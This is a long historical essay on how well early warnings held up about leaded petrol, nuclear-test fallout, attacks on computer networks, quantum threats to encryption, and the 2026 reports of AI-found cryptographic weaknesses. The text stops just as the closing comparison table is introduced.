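An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the petrol and air more before the spark. But under full load the mixture could burn sixty or seventy times too fast, which made the engine knock and might damage it, as Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors (GM), explained in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). Kettering's team, led by Thomas Midgley, looked for a fuel additive to stop the knocking. In December 1921 they found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol would do it, at a cost of about a penny, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005). The compound breaks down in the cylinder into fine particles that slow the reactions that cause knock. Much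 of the lead then leaves through the exhaust.

In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the Public Health Service, warned that leaded petrol would be "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang near the ground in busy streets, according to Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?*. A division head at the service opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry for data. When Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, asked about safety, Midgley replied that GM had thought about it seriously but that "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923 as Ethyl, a name that didn't mention lead.

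### The refinery deaths

In the last week of October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, which had just begun making tetraethyl lead. Rosner and Markowitz report that another 35 of the plant's 49 workers had tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. At a press conference Midgley washed his hands in what he said was the same liquid, although he had recently spent a long holiday in Florida recovering from lead poisoning. New York and several other places banned the fuel. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, counts at least 17 deaths at the plants of the companies involved.

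The deaths were poor evidence of the danger to the public, because the workers had breathed concentrated fumes, while motorists used a fuel that contained about one part of tetraethyl lead in a thousand. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on exhaust gases, at first warned that a faulty car could cause "gas poisoning and mania" along Fifth Avenue, because GM had told him in 1922 that cars would carry undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank. Within days he corrected himself and said the real danger was slow poisoning by lead dust.

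The US Bureau of Mines had tested for that danger by exposing animals to exhaust. GM paid for the work, and the contract later gave the right to approve the results before publication to the Ethyl Corporation, which GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the fuel. The day after the fifth death, the bureau reported that a dangerous build-up of lead in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the cages had been well ventilated, so lead dust could not collect in them.

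### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming called doctors, company officials and trade unionists to Washington to argue the matter out. Henderson offered a calculation. He knew how much carbon monoxide there was in New York's streets and how much lead would come out of an exhaust with it, so he could estimate what someone in heavy traffic would breathe in over ten hours:

lead inhaled = 4,000 litres of air × 1/10,000 carbon monoxide × 1.4 mg of lead per litre of carbon monoxide ≈ 0.6 mg

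He put the dose at half a milligram, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. The half-milligram figure was much too high. It implies more than 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, but government scientists who sampled three American cities in the early 1960s found between 1.4 and 25.

Hamilton argued that lead was "a slow and cumulative poison" that seldom produced striking symptoms. She said a company could control conditions in a factory, but asked how anyone would control the whole country. She urged the chemists to find a different additive. David Edsall, also of Harvard, said that for every person with recognisable lead poisoning many more had vague ill health, so reports that nobody had been sick were worth very little. His colleague Joseph Aub calculated that the country's cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year, and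 wanted proof that this was harmless before sales resumed.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further at a time when people expected oil to run short. He thought it would be a blunder to give it up "merely because of our fears". The industry's best evidence was that drivers had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol and nobody knew of a motorist it had poisoned. Henry Vaughan, a health official from Detroit, had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel or the additive and found no illness he could blame on it. He added that cars killed about one person a day in Detroit and nobody had banned them. Henderson answered that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

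The two sides also disagreed about whether there was any alternative to lead. Company officials said there was none, but Kovarik found that GM's own researchers had studied alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and that Midgley called it "the fuel of the future" in a private memo. Standard Oil was already selling petrol mixed with benzene, but this wasn't a safe substitute, since Howard himself told the conference that benzene caused a dangerous anaemia. Alcohol was a better substitute, though it had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel.

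Cumming had no legal power to ban the product. The conference asked him to appoint a committee of experts. The company had stopped sales two weeks earlier and kept them suspended in the meantime.

### What the committee found

The U.S. Public Health Service (1926) examined 252 men in Ohio for the committee. The examiners did not know who had been exposed, except for the doctor who took each man's work history. They looked for symptoms, for damaged red blood cells and for lead in the men's faeces.

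| Group | Number of men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash from faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and petrol station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and petrol station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers in factories with lead dust | 61 | Over 80% |

In *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, a committee (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) reported that drivers who used leaded petrol showed no sign of absorbing more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it had absorbed a little more, but had no symptoms. The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban if proper regulations controlled the fuel.

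They acknowledged that they had examined few men, exposed for about two years, and warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation must not lapse and asked Congress to pay for further research. The study was careful for its time, with control groups and blind examinations, but it included no women or children and could not have detected a small effect on the mind.

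### Forty years of industry research

The Ethyl Corporation, not the government, paid for the work to continue, through its medical director, Robert Kehoe, who was also a professor in Cincinnati. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that there was virtually no independent research for several decades, and that people mistook "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm".

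Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that he found lead even in men from Columbus, Ohio, where he said nobody had ever sold leaded petrol. Edsall blamed a technical error, and Aub insisted that normal people excreted no lead. Kehoe was right about this, and the committee soon found small amounts of lead in ten laboratory workers with no known exposure. But he later argued that lead in the body was natural and did no harm below a threshold, which he set at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults.

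The geochemist Clair Patterson was trying to work out the age of the earth from traces of lead in meteorites when he found that lead from modern life contaminated everything in his laboratory. In 1965 he argued that people had mistaken typical levels of lead in the body for natural ones. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives an estimate of 0.016 micrograms per decilitre of blood for pre-industrial people. American children averaged about a thousand times that in the late 1970s, and 99.8% of those under six had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, so researchers could hardly find an unexposed child for comparison.

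Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, got round part of the problem by collecting children's milk teeth, which retain lead from past exposure. In 1979, 57 years after Clark's letter, he reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and in class, although none had symptoms. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, nobody had convincing evidence of such an effect before then.

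Later studies found no safe threshold. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites one in which IQ fell most steeply at levels Kehoe had thought harmless. Children lost an estimated 7.4 points as their blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and another 2.5 as it rose from 10 to 30.

### Phase-out and the size of the harm

The United States issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting it in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. But demand for leaded petrol was already set to fall, because carmakers were about to fit catalytic converters to meet new smog rules, and lead ruins the converters. Kovarik reports that American children's average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 in 1996, the year the United States banned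 leaded petrol for road vehicles. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to high levels of lead when young, and puts the total loss at 824 million IQ points. KFF Health News' *Exposure To Lead In Gas As Kids Dulled IQ* (2022) gives the average loss as 2.6 points. That average must be for the whole population, since 824 million divided by 2.6 is about 317 million people. The study combined past blood lead levels with results from other research. Some of the lead came from paint, pipes and food cans rather than petrol.

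A later study by the same group attributes at least 151 million cases of mental disorder over 75 years to lead from petrol, according to the University of Virginia's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure*. *Patterns of global burden of 13 diseases attributable to lead exposure, 1990–2019* estimates that lead from all sources caused about 900,000 deaths worldwide in 2019 (range 550,000 to 1.3 million). Nobody knows how many of these deaths were due to petrol.

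The warning was correct overall, although its details were wrong. Henderson overestimated how much lead people would breathe, and everyone underestimated how much damage a little lead could do, so the errors partly cancelled out. The critics talked mostly about garage workers and people in traffic, while the worst effects were on children's brains. Henderson was most accurate about how slowly the public and the government would respond. In a speech that *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates to April 1925, he predicted that the poisoning would develop so insidiously that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before they noticed.

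Most of the people who warned about leaded petrol were doctors, physiologists and chemists, while the engine builders gave reassurances. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, so Clark and Henderson only had to see that car exhaust would expose everyone to it, whereas Szilárd had to imagine a new kind of harm. This makes their success less surprising and the industry's confidence harder to excuse.

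### Fallout near the tests

The dangers of radiation were newer, but physicists foresaw fallout before anyone had built a bomb. Frisch and Peierls predicted a deadly radioactive strip in 1940, and one appeared downwind of the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. White ash fell on about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Americans took two to three days to evacuate the islanders, some of whom had radiation burns and lost hair. One of the fishermen died that September. Most of the children on Rongelap, the worst-hit inhabited island, later developed growths in the thyroid, a gland that absorbs radioactive iodine.

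Hydrogen bombs also threw debris into the upper atmosphere, and it fell all over the world for years. Strontium-90, which behaves like calcium in the body, passed from grass to milk to children's bones. These doses were tiny, and nobody could identify a particular person they had harmed.

### Sakharov's and Pauling's estimates

Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, worked out a death toll in 1957 and published it the next year. American weapons scientists were promising a "clean" bomb that would produce very little fallout. Sakharov replied that even a clean hydrogen bomb gives off neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14. This enters every living thing and stays radioactive for thousands of years. He assumed that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose:

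victims = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

Sakharov estimated that each megaton exploded would result in 6,600 victims from carbon-14 alone, over about 8,000 years, and 10,000 when he included other fallout. Tests up to then totalled about 50 megatons, which implied half a million victims. In 1961 he helped build a 50-megaton bomb, which would result in 330,000 victims by his carbon-14 estimate.

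In January 1958, the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. That November, he estimated in *Science* that carbon-14 from one year of tests would eventually cause serious defects in 55,000 children, 170,000 stillbirths and childhood deaths, and an even larger number of deaths among embryos and newborns.

Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the American hydrogen bomb, thought this alarmist. He and the physicist Albert Latter compared the danger of worldwide fallout to being an ounce overweight, and Teller doubted that such small doses did any harm. At its peak in 1963, fallout added only about 5% to the average person's natural radiation dose. The comparison does not strictly contradict Sakharov, because each person's risk was minute but billions of people shared it, most of them not yet born.

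In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water, partly because of fear of fallout and partly because of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had told Americans that the number of children with cancer might seem small to some, but that "it is not a statistical issue". Sakharov recalled pressing the Soviet government to accept a ban that left out underground tests. France continued to test in the air until 1974 and China until 1980, but new fallout dropped sharply.

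### Counting deaths that nobody can see

In 2005 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Cancer Institute reported to Congress that fallout from all countries' nuclear tests might eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The estimate implied about 22,000 extra cancer cases, on top of some 60 million that the same population would get anyway. No study could detect an increase of one case in every 2,700, especially as smoking and diet change cancer rates far more.

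More people would help less than one might expect, because the number needed rises with the square of the fall in dose:

people needed ∝ 1 ÷ dose²

Fallout gave most people only a few millisieverts of radiation over several decades. If 500 people are enough to detect the effect of 1,000 millisieverts, a very high dose, a study needs 5 million to detect the effect of 10 millisieverts. Studies of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors clearly show extra cancers at doses above about 100 millisieverts, so official estimates of the risk at lower doses are made by extending a line down from there.

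The United Nations committee on radiation calculated in 1993 that the world's atmospheric tests would deliver 30 million person-sieverts, most of it from carbon-14 over the next 10,000 years. At the usual risk of 5% per sievert, that dose would cause about 1.5 million deaths, 350,000 of them before 2200. Sakharov's rule of 10,000 victims per megaton gives 4.4 million for all the tests, about three times as many, but he counted inherited illness as well as deaths and assumed a future population of 30 billion. The committee now advises against predicting deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations, because the true risk at such doses could be lower, higher or zero.

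Pauling's figures have proved less accurate. Doctors examined more than 70,000 babies born in Hiroshima and Nagasaki after the war and found no clear increase in birth defects among those whose parents had been exposed to radiation. The main danger has turned out to be cancer.

The accuracy of the fallout warnings is therefore hard to judge. The prediction of deadly contamination near an explosion was correct. The warning about continued testing was only partly tested, because it helped bring about a ban that prevented much of the exposure. The tests that did take place probably caused the predicted deaths, but nobody will ever be able to count them.

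### Why one remedy took six years and the other fifty

| | Leaded petrol | Worldwide fallout |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence behind the warning | Centuries of poisoning at higher doses | Bomb survivors, radiologists and patients treated with X-rays |
| Warning to first major limit | 1922 to 1973, in the United States | 1957 to 1963 |
| Who had to act | Oil companies and carmakers, then every government | Mainly three governments |
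| Substitute | Alcohol, benzene, better refining | Underground tests |
| Evidence of harm since | Measured in children from 1979 | Measured only in people with larger doses |

The warning about leaded petrol had better evidence than the warning about fallout, but it took much longer to have an effect. Only a few governments produced fallout, and they could keep developing weapons through underground tests, so the ban did little to hinder them. Leaded petrol earned its makers a fortune, and in 1925 no federal official had the power to stop them.

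Fallout was also easier to trace than lead from petrol. Almost no strontium-90 exists in nature, so any found in a child's tooth had come from a bomb. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected about 300,000 milk teeth and showed that the strontium-90 in them was rising as the tests went on. Lead had been in paint, pipes and food long before it was in petrol, which made it easy for Kehoe to argue that it was normal for everyone to have a little in their body.

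## Attack and abuse on the internet

Most of the serious harm on the internet is deliberate, unlike the poisoning of children by leaded petrol. The people who do it reach their victims through a network that is working as its designers intended. Researchers began warning about such people in the 1960s, about thirty years before the public went online. They were right about most of what they described, but the network's designers took little notice.

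### Warnings about shared computers

In the 1960s a computer cost so much that many people had to share one, often from distant terminals over telephone lines. Sharing became a political issue in 1965, when the American government considered a National Data Center that would pool federal agencies' statistics. *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) recounts hearings in July 1966 at which Paul Baran told a House committee that the computer industry would itself have to protect privacy to avoid outside regulation. The government never built the centre.

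In his 1967 conference paper, Baran's colleague Willis Ware listed the places where an intruder might get in. He also expected computer networks to "inevitably go international" and wondered whether a foreign government might attack an American company's privacy protections. He asked how a businessman could know that the manufacturer had not left itself a secret way in.

Ware was less accurate about the size of the threat. He thought attackers would put far fewer resources into breaking into civilian systems than foreign agents put into military ones. But he foresaw that owners would pay only for protection against dangers they could see. At the same conference, Petersen and Turn (1967), in *System Implications of Information Privacy*, proposed defences such as one-time passwords, and thought engineers could make the cost proportional to the amount of protection a customer wanted.

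That June the Pentagon asked ARPA, its research agency, to set up a task force on the problem, with Ware as chairman. The task force reported in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that engineers could build a secure system for a closed group of vetted users with guarded terminals and protected lines, but not yet one that was also open to unvetted users on ordinary lines. It therefore advised against putting sensitive information on an open system.

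Lawrence Roberts, who was in charge of ARPANET, sat on the task force's steering group, so the network's builders must have known about the problem. ARPANET was broadly consistent with the task force's advice, because it mainly carried unclassified research. The trouble came later, when people connected medical records, bank accounts and power stations to the internet.

Few outsiders could read the task force's advice because its report was classified. The task force said that everything in the report could be found in a well-stocked technical library, but classified it because it would look like official policy. Ware (2000), in a note with the same title as the report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, recalled that the report stayed classified for nine years.

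The US Air Force commissioned another study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported that computer designers had considered only a "benign environment", in which users might make mistakes but would not attack. Teams that tried to break into existing systems had succeeded every time. Anderson's panel added that even a failed attempt would prove little, because the team might have missed a flaw. The panel saw little chance of securing a system whose designers had not planned for security from the start. It also thought that Ware's task force might have done some harm, because the task force's criteria for a secure system were necessary but not sufficient.

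### Intruders and junk mail

By the end of 1973, the attacks that people had warned about were happening. Bob Metcalfe, who had just helped invent the Ethernet networking system, wrote to his fellow ARPANET engineers that two major machines had recently crashed "under suspicious circumstances". On a third, two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the password that controlled the whole system. In *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care*, Metcalfe (1973) gave three reasons why the network was vulnerable. People chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their initials or the name of their computer spelled backwards. Anyone who knew the right telephone number could dial into the network without giving a name. And some people enjoyed breaking into systems, even though everyone knew it was easy.

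Two years later, another ARPANET engineer, Jon Postel, pointed out in *On the Junk Mail Problem* (Postel, 1975) that a computer on the network had no way to refuse messages. A faulty machine could therefore send a computer so many messages that the computer had no time left to serve its own users, which Postel called a "denial of service". He suggested letting a computer tell the network to stop delivering messages from a particular source.

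People often cite Postel's note as the first warning about junk email because of its title. Brett Watson, commenting on an article by Falk (2008), objected that the note "foreshadows the denial of service attack, not spam", because Postel's messages were network packets, the small blocks of data a network carries. Watson is right about the kind of harm. Postel was also thinking mainly of broken machines, though he mentioned sources that were "simply annoying". The first well-known junk email came in 1978, when a salesman advertised a new computer to about 400 ARPANET users.

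### Cohen's viruses

In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, tested how fast a hostile program could take over a shared computer. He spent eight hours writing a virus, a program that copies itself into other programs. He hid it in a new tool for displaying files and announced the tool on the computer's bulletin board. A program normally has all the permissions of the person who runs it, so whenever someone tried the tool, the virus could infect that person's programs. Once an administrator ran an infected program, Cohen controlled the machine.

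*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) reports five trials, each of which gave Cohen full control in under an hour. The fastest took under five minutes, and the average was under thirty. Cohen had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him. He deliberately exploited no programming errors, so fixing such errors would not have stopped him.

Cohen then tried a system designed to follow military rules, which stop users from reading files above their security level or passing secrets to a lower one. These rules prevent leaks, but they don't stop someone with a high clearance from running a program that came from a lower level. Cohen had never used that type of computer, but after 26 hours on it he could show a virus spreading from one security level to a higher one.

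Cohen also measured how much people shared programs on two ordinary systems. On one of them, a virus that started in a system account would have reached 160 users on average, each about a minute after logging in. From an ordinary user's account, it would have reached 24 users in ten hours. A few users did most of the sharing, and administrators tended to try new programs as soon as anyone announced them.

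*Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen 1984) gave a short proof that perfect virus detection is impossible. For any detector, an attacker can write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the detector is wrong whichever answer it gives. Antivirus software can still catch most viruses.

The administrators reacted by banning further experiments, including ones that might have improved security. Cohen complained that such a ban stops only honest people. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, took viruses more seriously. A declassified article from the agency, *Computer Virus Infections*, calls the threat very real and cites trials in which people needed only 6 to 30 hours to write a virus.

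### Why one bad user is enough

The internet has the same weakness as these shared computers. It will carry a packet from anyone to any connected machine, and the receiving machine has to deal with it. If the programs on that machine assume that whoever sent the packet means well, its safety depends on the least trustworthy person who can reach it. The chance that at least one such person exists rises quickly with the size of the network:

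chance of at least one attacker = 1 − (1 − share of users who would attack)ⁿ

where n is the number of users. If one user in 10,000 would attack, a network of 100 people has a 1% chance of containing an attacker. With 1,000 people the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 an attacker is practically certain. At the same rate, today's internet of roughly six billion people would have 600,000 attackers. As with cars, a risk that seemed small in a few hands became serious when everyone had access.

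### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to run it, onto the internet. It got in through errors in two common programs, one of which handled email. It also used lists of trusted machines, whose users could log in without a password, and it guessed passwords. It first tried guesses such as the user's own name and the account name spelled backwards, then a list of 432 common words. Metcalfe had complained about easily guessed passwords 15 years earlier.

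Morris apparently did not want to damage anything. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it kept running anyway, probably so that administrators could not keep it out with a fake copy. That rate was much too high. A machine that the worm reached 100 times would run about 14 extra copies, and many computers became too slow to use.

The usual figure for the worm's reach, 6,000 computers or a tenth of the internet, is a guess. According to the programmer Paul Graham, a friend of Morris, someone estimated that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have reached 10% of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll surveyed the network and found about 2,000 infected machines after fifteen hours. Estimates of the cost ran from $100,000 to $10 million. Even by the lower count, one student was able to disable a large part of the network overnight.

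Other harms took longer to reach a large scale.

| Warning | Early large-scale case | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1967: foreign governments may attack companies' networks | 2009: hackers in China broke into Google and at least 20 other companies | 42 years |
| 1973: strangers will get in by guessing passwords | 1988: the Morris worm | 15 years |
| 1975: unwanted messages can overwhelm a machine | 2000: floods of traffic blocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay | 25 years |
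| 1984: viruses will spread through networks | 2000: ILOVEYOU spread by email to millions of computers | 16 years |

All four warnings were right about the kind of harm. None included a date or an estimate of how large the harm would be, which made them easier to get right. The 1967 warning was the most impressive, because Ware reasoned about international networks before any existed. Metcalfe was describing break-ins that had already begun, and Cohen had already tested his warning by experiment.

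### Why the designers changed so little

One reason was money. In *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy* (1968), Baran argued that engineers often ignored privacy because they were trained to do a task as cheaply as possible. He wanted engineering schools to change what they taught.

The first ARPANET switches also had only about 24 kilobytes of memory, less than a small photograph takes up now, and encrypting every message would have slowed them badly. The best method for strangers to exchange secret keys did not become public until 1976. British government mathematicians had found it a few years earlier but kept it secret until 1997. Vint Cerf, who designed the internet's basic rules with Robert Kahn, has said he worked with the NSA on a secure version in the 1970s but could not share the classified technology with the university researchers building the public one. The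 United States also restricted exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s.

The designers had other priorities. Cerf told the *Washington Post* in 2015 that they had not focused on how someone might deliberately wreck the system, because getting it to work at all was hard enough. David Clark of MIT, another leading designer, told the paper that they did think about security but expected to be able to keep untrustworthy people off the network. That was reasonable when the users were a few thousand researchers whose employers could dismiss them, but impossible with the general public. In August 1988, three months before the worm, Clark had published a list of the internet's design goals in order of importance. The list did not include security. The first goal was to connect existing networks, and the second was to keep working when parts failed.

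Some defenders of the designers argue that a locked-down network might never have spread. Nobody needed permission to connect a new kind of machine or offer a new service, so Tim Berners-Lee could start the World Wide Web from a physics laboratory. There was also a technical argument for leaving security out of the network. In 1981 Clark and two colleagues pointed out that even if a network encrypts messages, the computers at each end still have to check who sent them, so it makes sense to do the whole job there. One of the colleagues, Jerome Saltzer, had served on Ware's task force.

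France's Minitel is a partial counterexample. The state telephone company ran this network of home terminals from the early 1980s and controlled who could offer services on it. About 25 million people used it at its peak, so a controlled network could become popular. But the company gave most of the terminals away, and the system never caught on abroad. It closed in 2012, after the internet had overtaken it.

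The defence is a more convincing argument against a closed network than against the modest changes that Metcalfe and Postel wanted. Making callers identify themselves, rejecting obvious passwords and letting a computer refuse messages from a nuisance sender would have taken little effort and would not have kept honest users away. The worm also used programming errors, so these changes would not have stopped it completely, but they would have left it fewer ways in.

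Engineers did later add a lot of protection. Netscape introduced encryption for web pages in the mid-1990s, and it now covers more than nine in ten of the pages people load. Anderson's panel was too gloomy about adding protection late if its warning applies to messages in transit, but closer to the truth about the computers at each end, for which software companies still issue urgent fixes every month.

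### What they missed

Early researchers, including Baran and Ware, worried mostly about theft of information. In a ransom attack, the criminal scrambles the victim's files and sells the victim the key, so he can make money even from files that are worthless to anyone else. The 1970 task force mentioned attackers who might prevent legitimate users from using a system, but it did not foresee that they would charge for restoring it.

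The first known ransomware attack came in 1989, when Joseph Popp, a biologist, mailed about 20,000 floppy disks that were supposed to contain information about AIDS. The program on them hid the victim's files and demanded $189. The scheme failed to make money, partly because specialists could work out the key from the program. In 1996 two cryptographers, Adam Young and Moti Yung, described how a criminal could avoid this mistake. The virus would carry a public key, which can lock files but not unlock them, and the criminal would keep the matching private key and ask for electronic money. Gangs began using this method on a large scale in 2013. In 2017 an attack called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers and made English hospitals cancel about 19,000 appointments. Young and Yung's warning was accurate and came 17 years before the method was widely used, but businesses and the public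 had already started to go online, so it was too late to influence the network's design.

Few network researchers worried about mass manipulation. Robert Taylor, the ARPA official who organised Ware's task force, wrote with J. C. R. Licklider in 1968 that people would be happier online because they could choose companions by shared interests instead of by where they lived. In 1996 the economists Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson warned that the same freedom might lead people to avoid anyone they disagreed with. Neither paper predicted organised campaigns using thousands of false accounts.

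The early warnings overlooked manipulation, and how much harm it has done is still in dispute. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya. But a study of American Twitter users found that Russian accounts had no measurable effect on their opinions or votes during the 2016 election.

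Warnings about the power of large platforms had appeared by 1970. In *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls*, Ware (1970) warned that a company that runs a data bank for profit "may not know nor care" what its clients do with the data. He wanted rules in place before data banks spread. Facebook fits his description well, because it let an outside app collect data on up to 87 million people, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data. In the late 1960s, Baran expected lenders and insurers to use computers to screen out risky customers, which would leave many people unable to get insurance or a job.

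As a remedy, Ware (1973), in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, supported a legal code for every automated system that held personal data, with civil and criminal penalties. The next year Congress passed the Privacy Act, which covered federal agencies but not most private companies. Baran and Ware foresaw what companies would do with personal data, but apparently not that a few companies would come to dominate the internet. People join the network their friends already use, so the largest one keeps growing, and its owner can then decide what billions of people see.

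### Quantum computers

Quantum computers, which do not yet exist in a useful form, also threaten the internet's encryption. They store information in the states of particles or tiny circuits and can do a few kinds of calculation far faster than ordinary computers. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the result is extremely hard. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a large enough quantum computer could recover them quickly.

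Shor's method factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when successive powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 49, which leaves a remainder of 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For the numbers used in real encryption, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer could find it efficiently. A version of this method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the main alternative to RSA.

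No quantum computer can yet do this for keys in real use, but waiting for one would be risky. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca has put the problem as a simple sum. Organisations are already too late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change systems > years until a quantum computer can break them

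If medical records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, the hospital should have started already unless a quantum computer that can break its current encryption is at least 28 years away.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016. They spent years attacking one another's proposals, and in 2022 two Belgian researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery. His warning remains unresolved. If everyone switches to the new standards in time, the warning will have prevented the harm it predicted, and people may dismiss it as they dismissed the year 2000 problem.

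### The weaknesses that AI found

In September 2026, *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned that AI might break public-key encryption without a quantum computer, simply by being good at mathematics. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive systems to move to the new standards faster, and mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies signed, also supported a faster move.

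The explanation came three days later, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

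The companies did not name the algorithms. Tsai (2026) collected outside reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, including one from the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda. Valsorda inferred from the government's wording, rather than from the attack itself, that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might be safe for now.

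Preparing for quantum computers therefore helped against a threat that hardly anyone had in mind when the work began. This was partly luck. But because Shor's method breaks both RSA and elliptic curves, NIST had to choose standards based on different mathematics, so an AI's discovery about the old mathematics did not carry over to them. The new standards were also ready, and many organisations had already started switching to them. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier that year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

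AI can find weaknesses in the new mathematics too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers but not yet in use. In November the company shared a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of NIST's three standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, found that against the actual standards the attack needs vastly more computing than older attacks, which are already far from practical. They are worried because longer keys would add much less protection against it than they had believed, and because someone will probably improve it. According to Otto, Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

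Some cryptographers still welcome AI's new skill at finding weaknesses in encryption. Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, wrote in July that the timing could hardly be better, because the world is already changing its encryption and can find the weak schemes before it depends on them. His optimism depends on AI leaving some hard problems unsolved. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that such attacks make cryptography stronger, much as Cohen did when administrators banned his viruses. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, since a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the old encryption. It also wants organisations to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to design systems so that they can replace any scheme quickly.

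## Which kinds of worry proved well founded

Most warnings that people would attack computer networks came true, but fears that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and that tumour viruses would escape from laboratories did not. Comparing these with the other cases shows whether some kinds of worry were more reliable than others.

The table below has 26 statements by practitioners. A warning that several people gave has one row, so Soddy's prediction of atomic weapons is in Szilárd's row. Kennedy and Snow are left out because neither was a practitioner. The only new statement is from Thomas Edison, who told the *New York World* in November 1895 that once motor vehicles replaced horses, "the danger to life will be much reduced". The car maker Winton (1930), in *Get A Horse! America’s Skepticism Toward the First Automobiles*, recalled showing the interview to his banker, who had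 just called him crazy for building a motor vehicle.

"Mechanism" means the author could point to a physical, biological or technical process behind the statement. "Experience" covers trials, accidents and earlier use. "Behaviour" means the statement depended on what people or governments would do. A "hit in part" got the kind of harm right but an important detail wrong.

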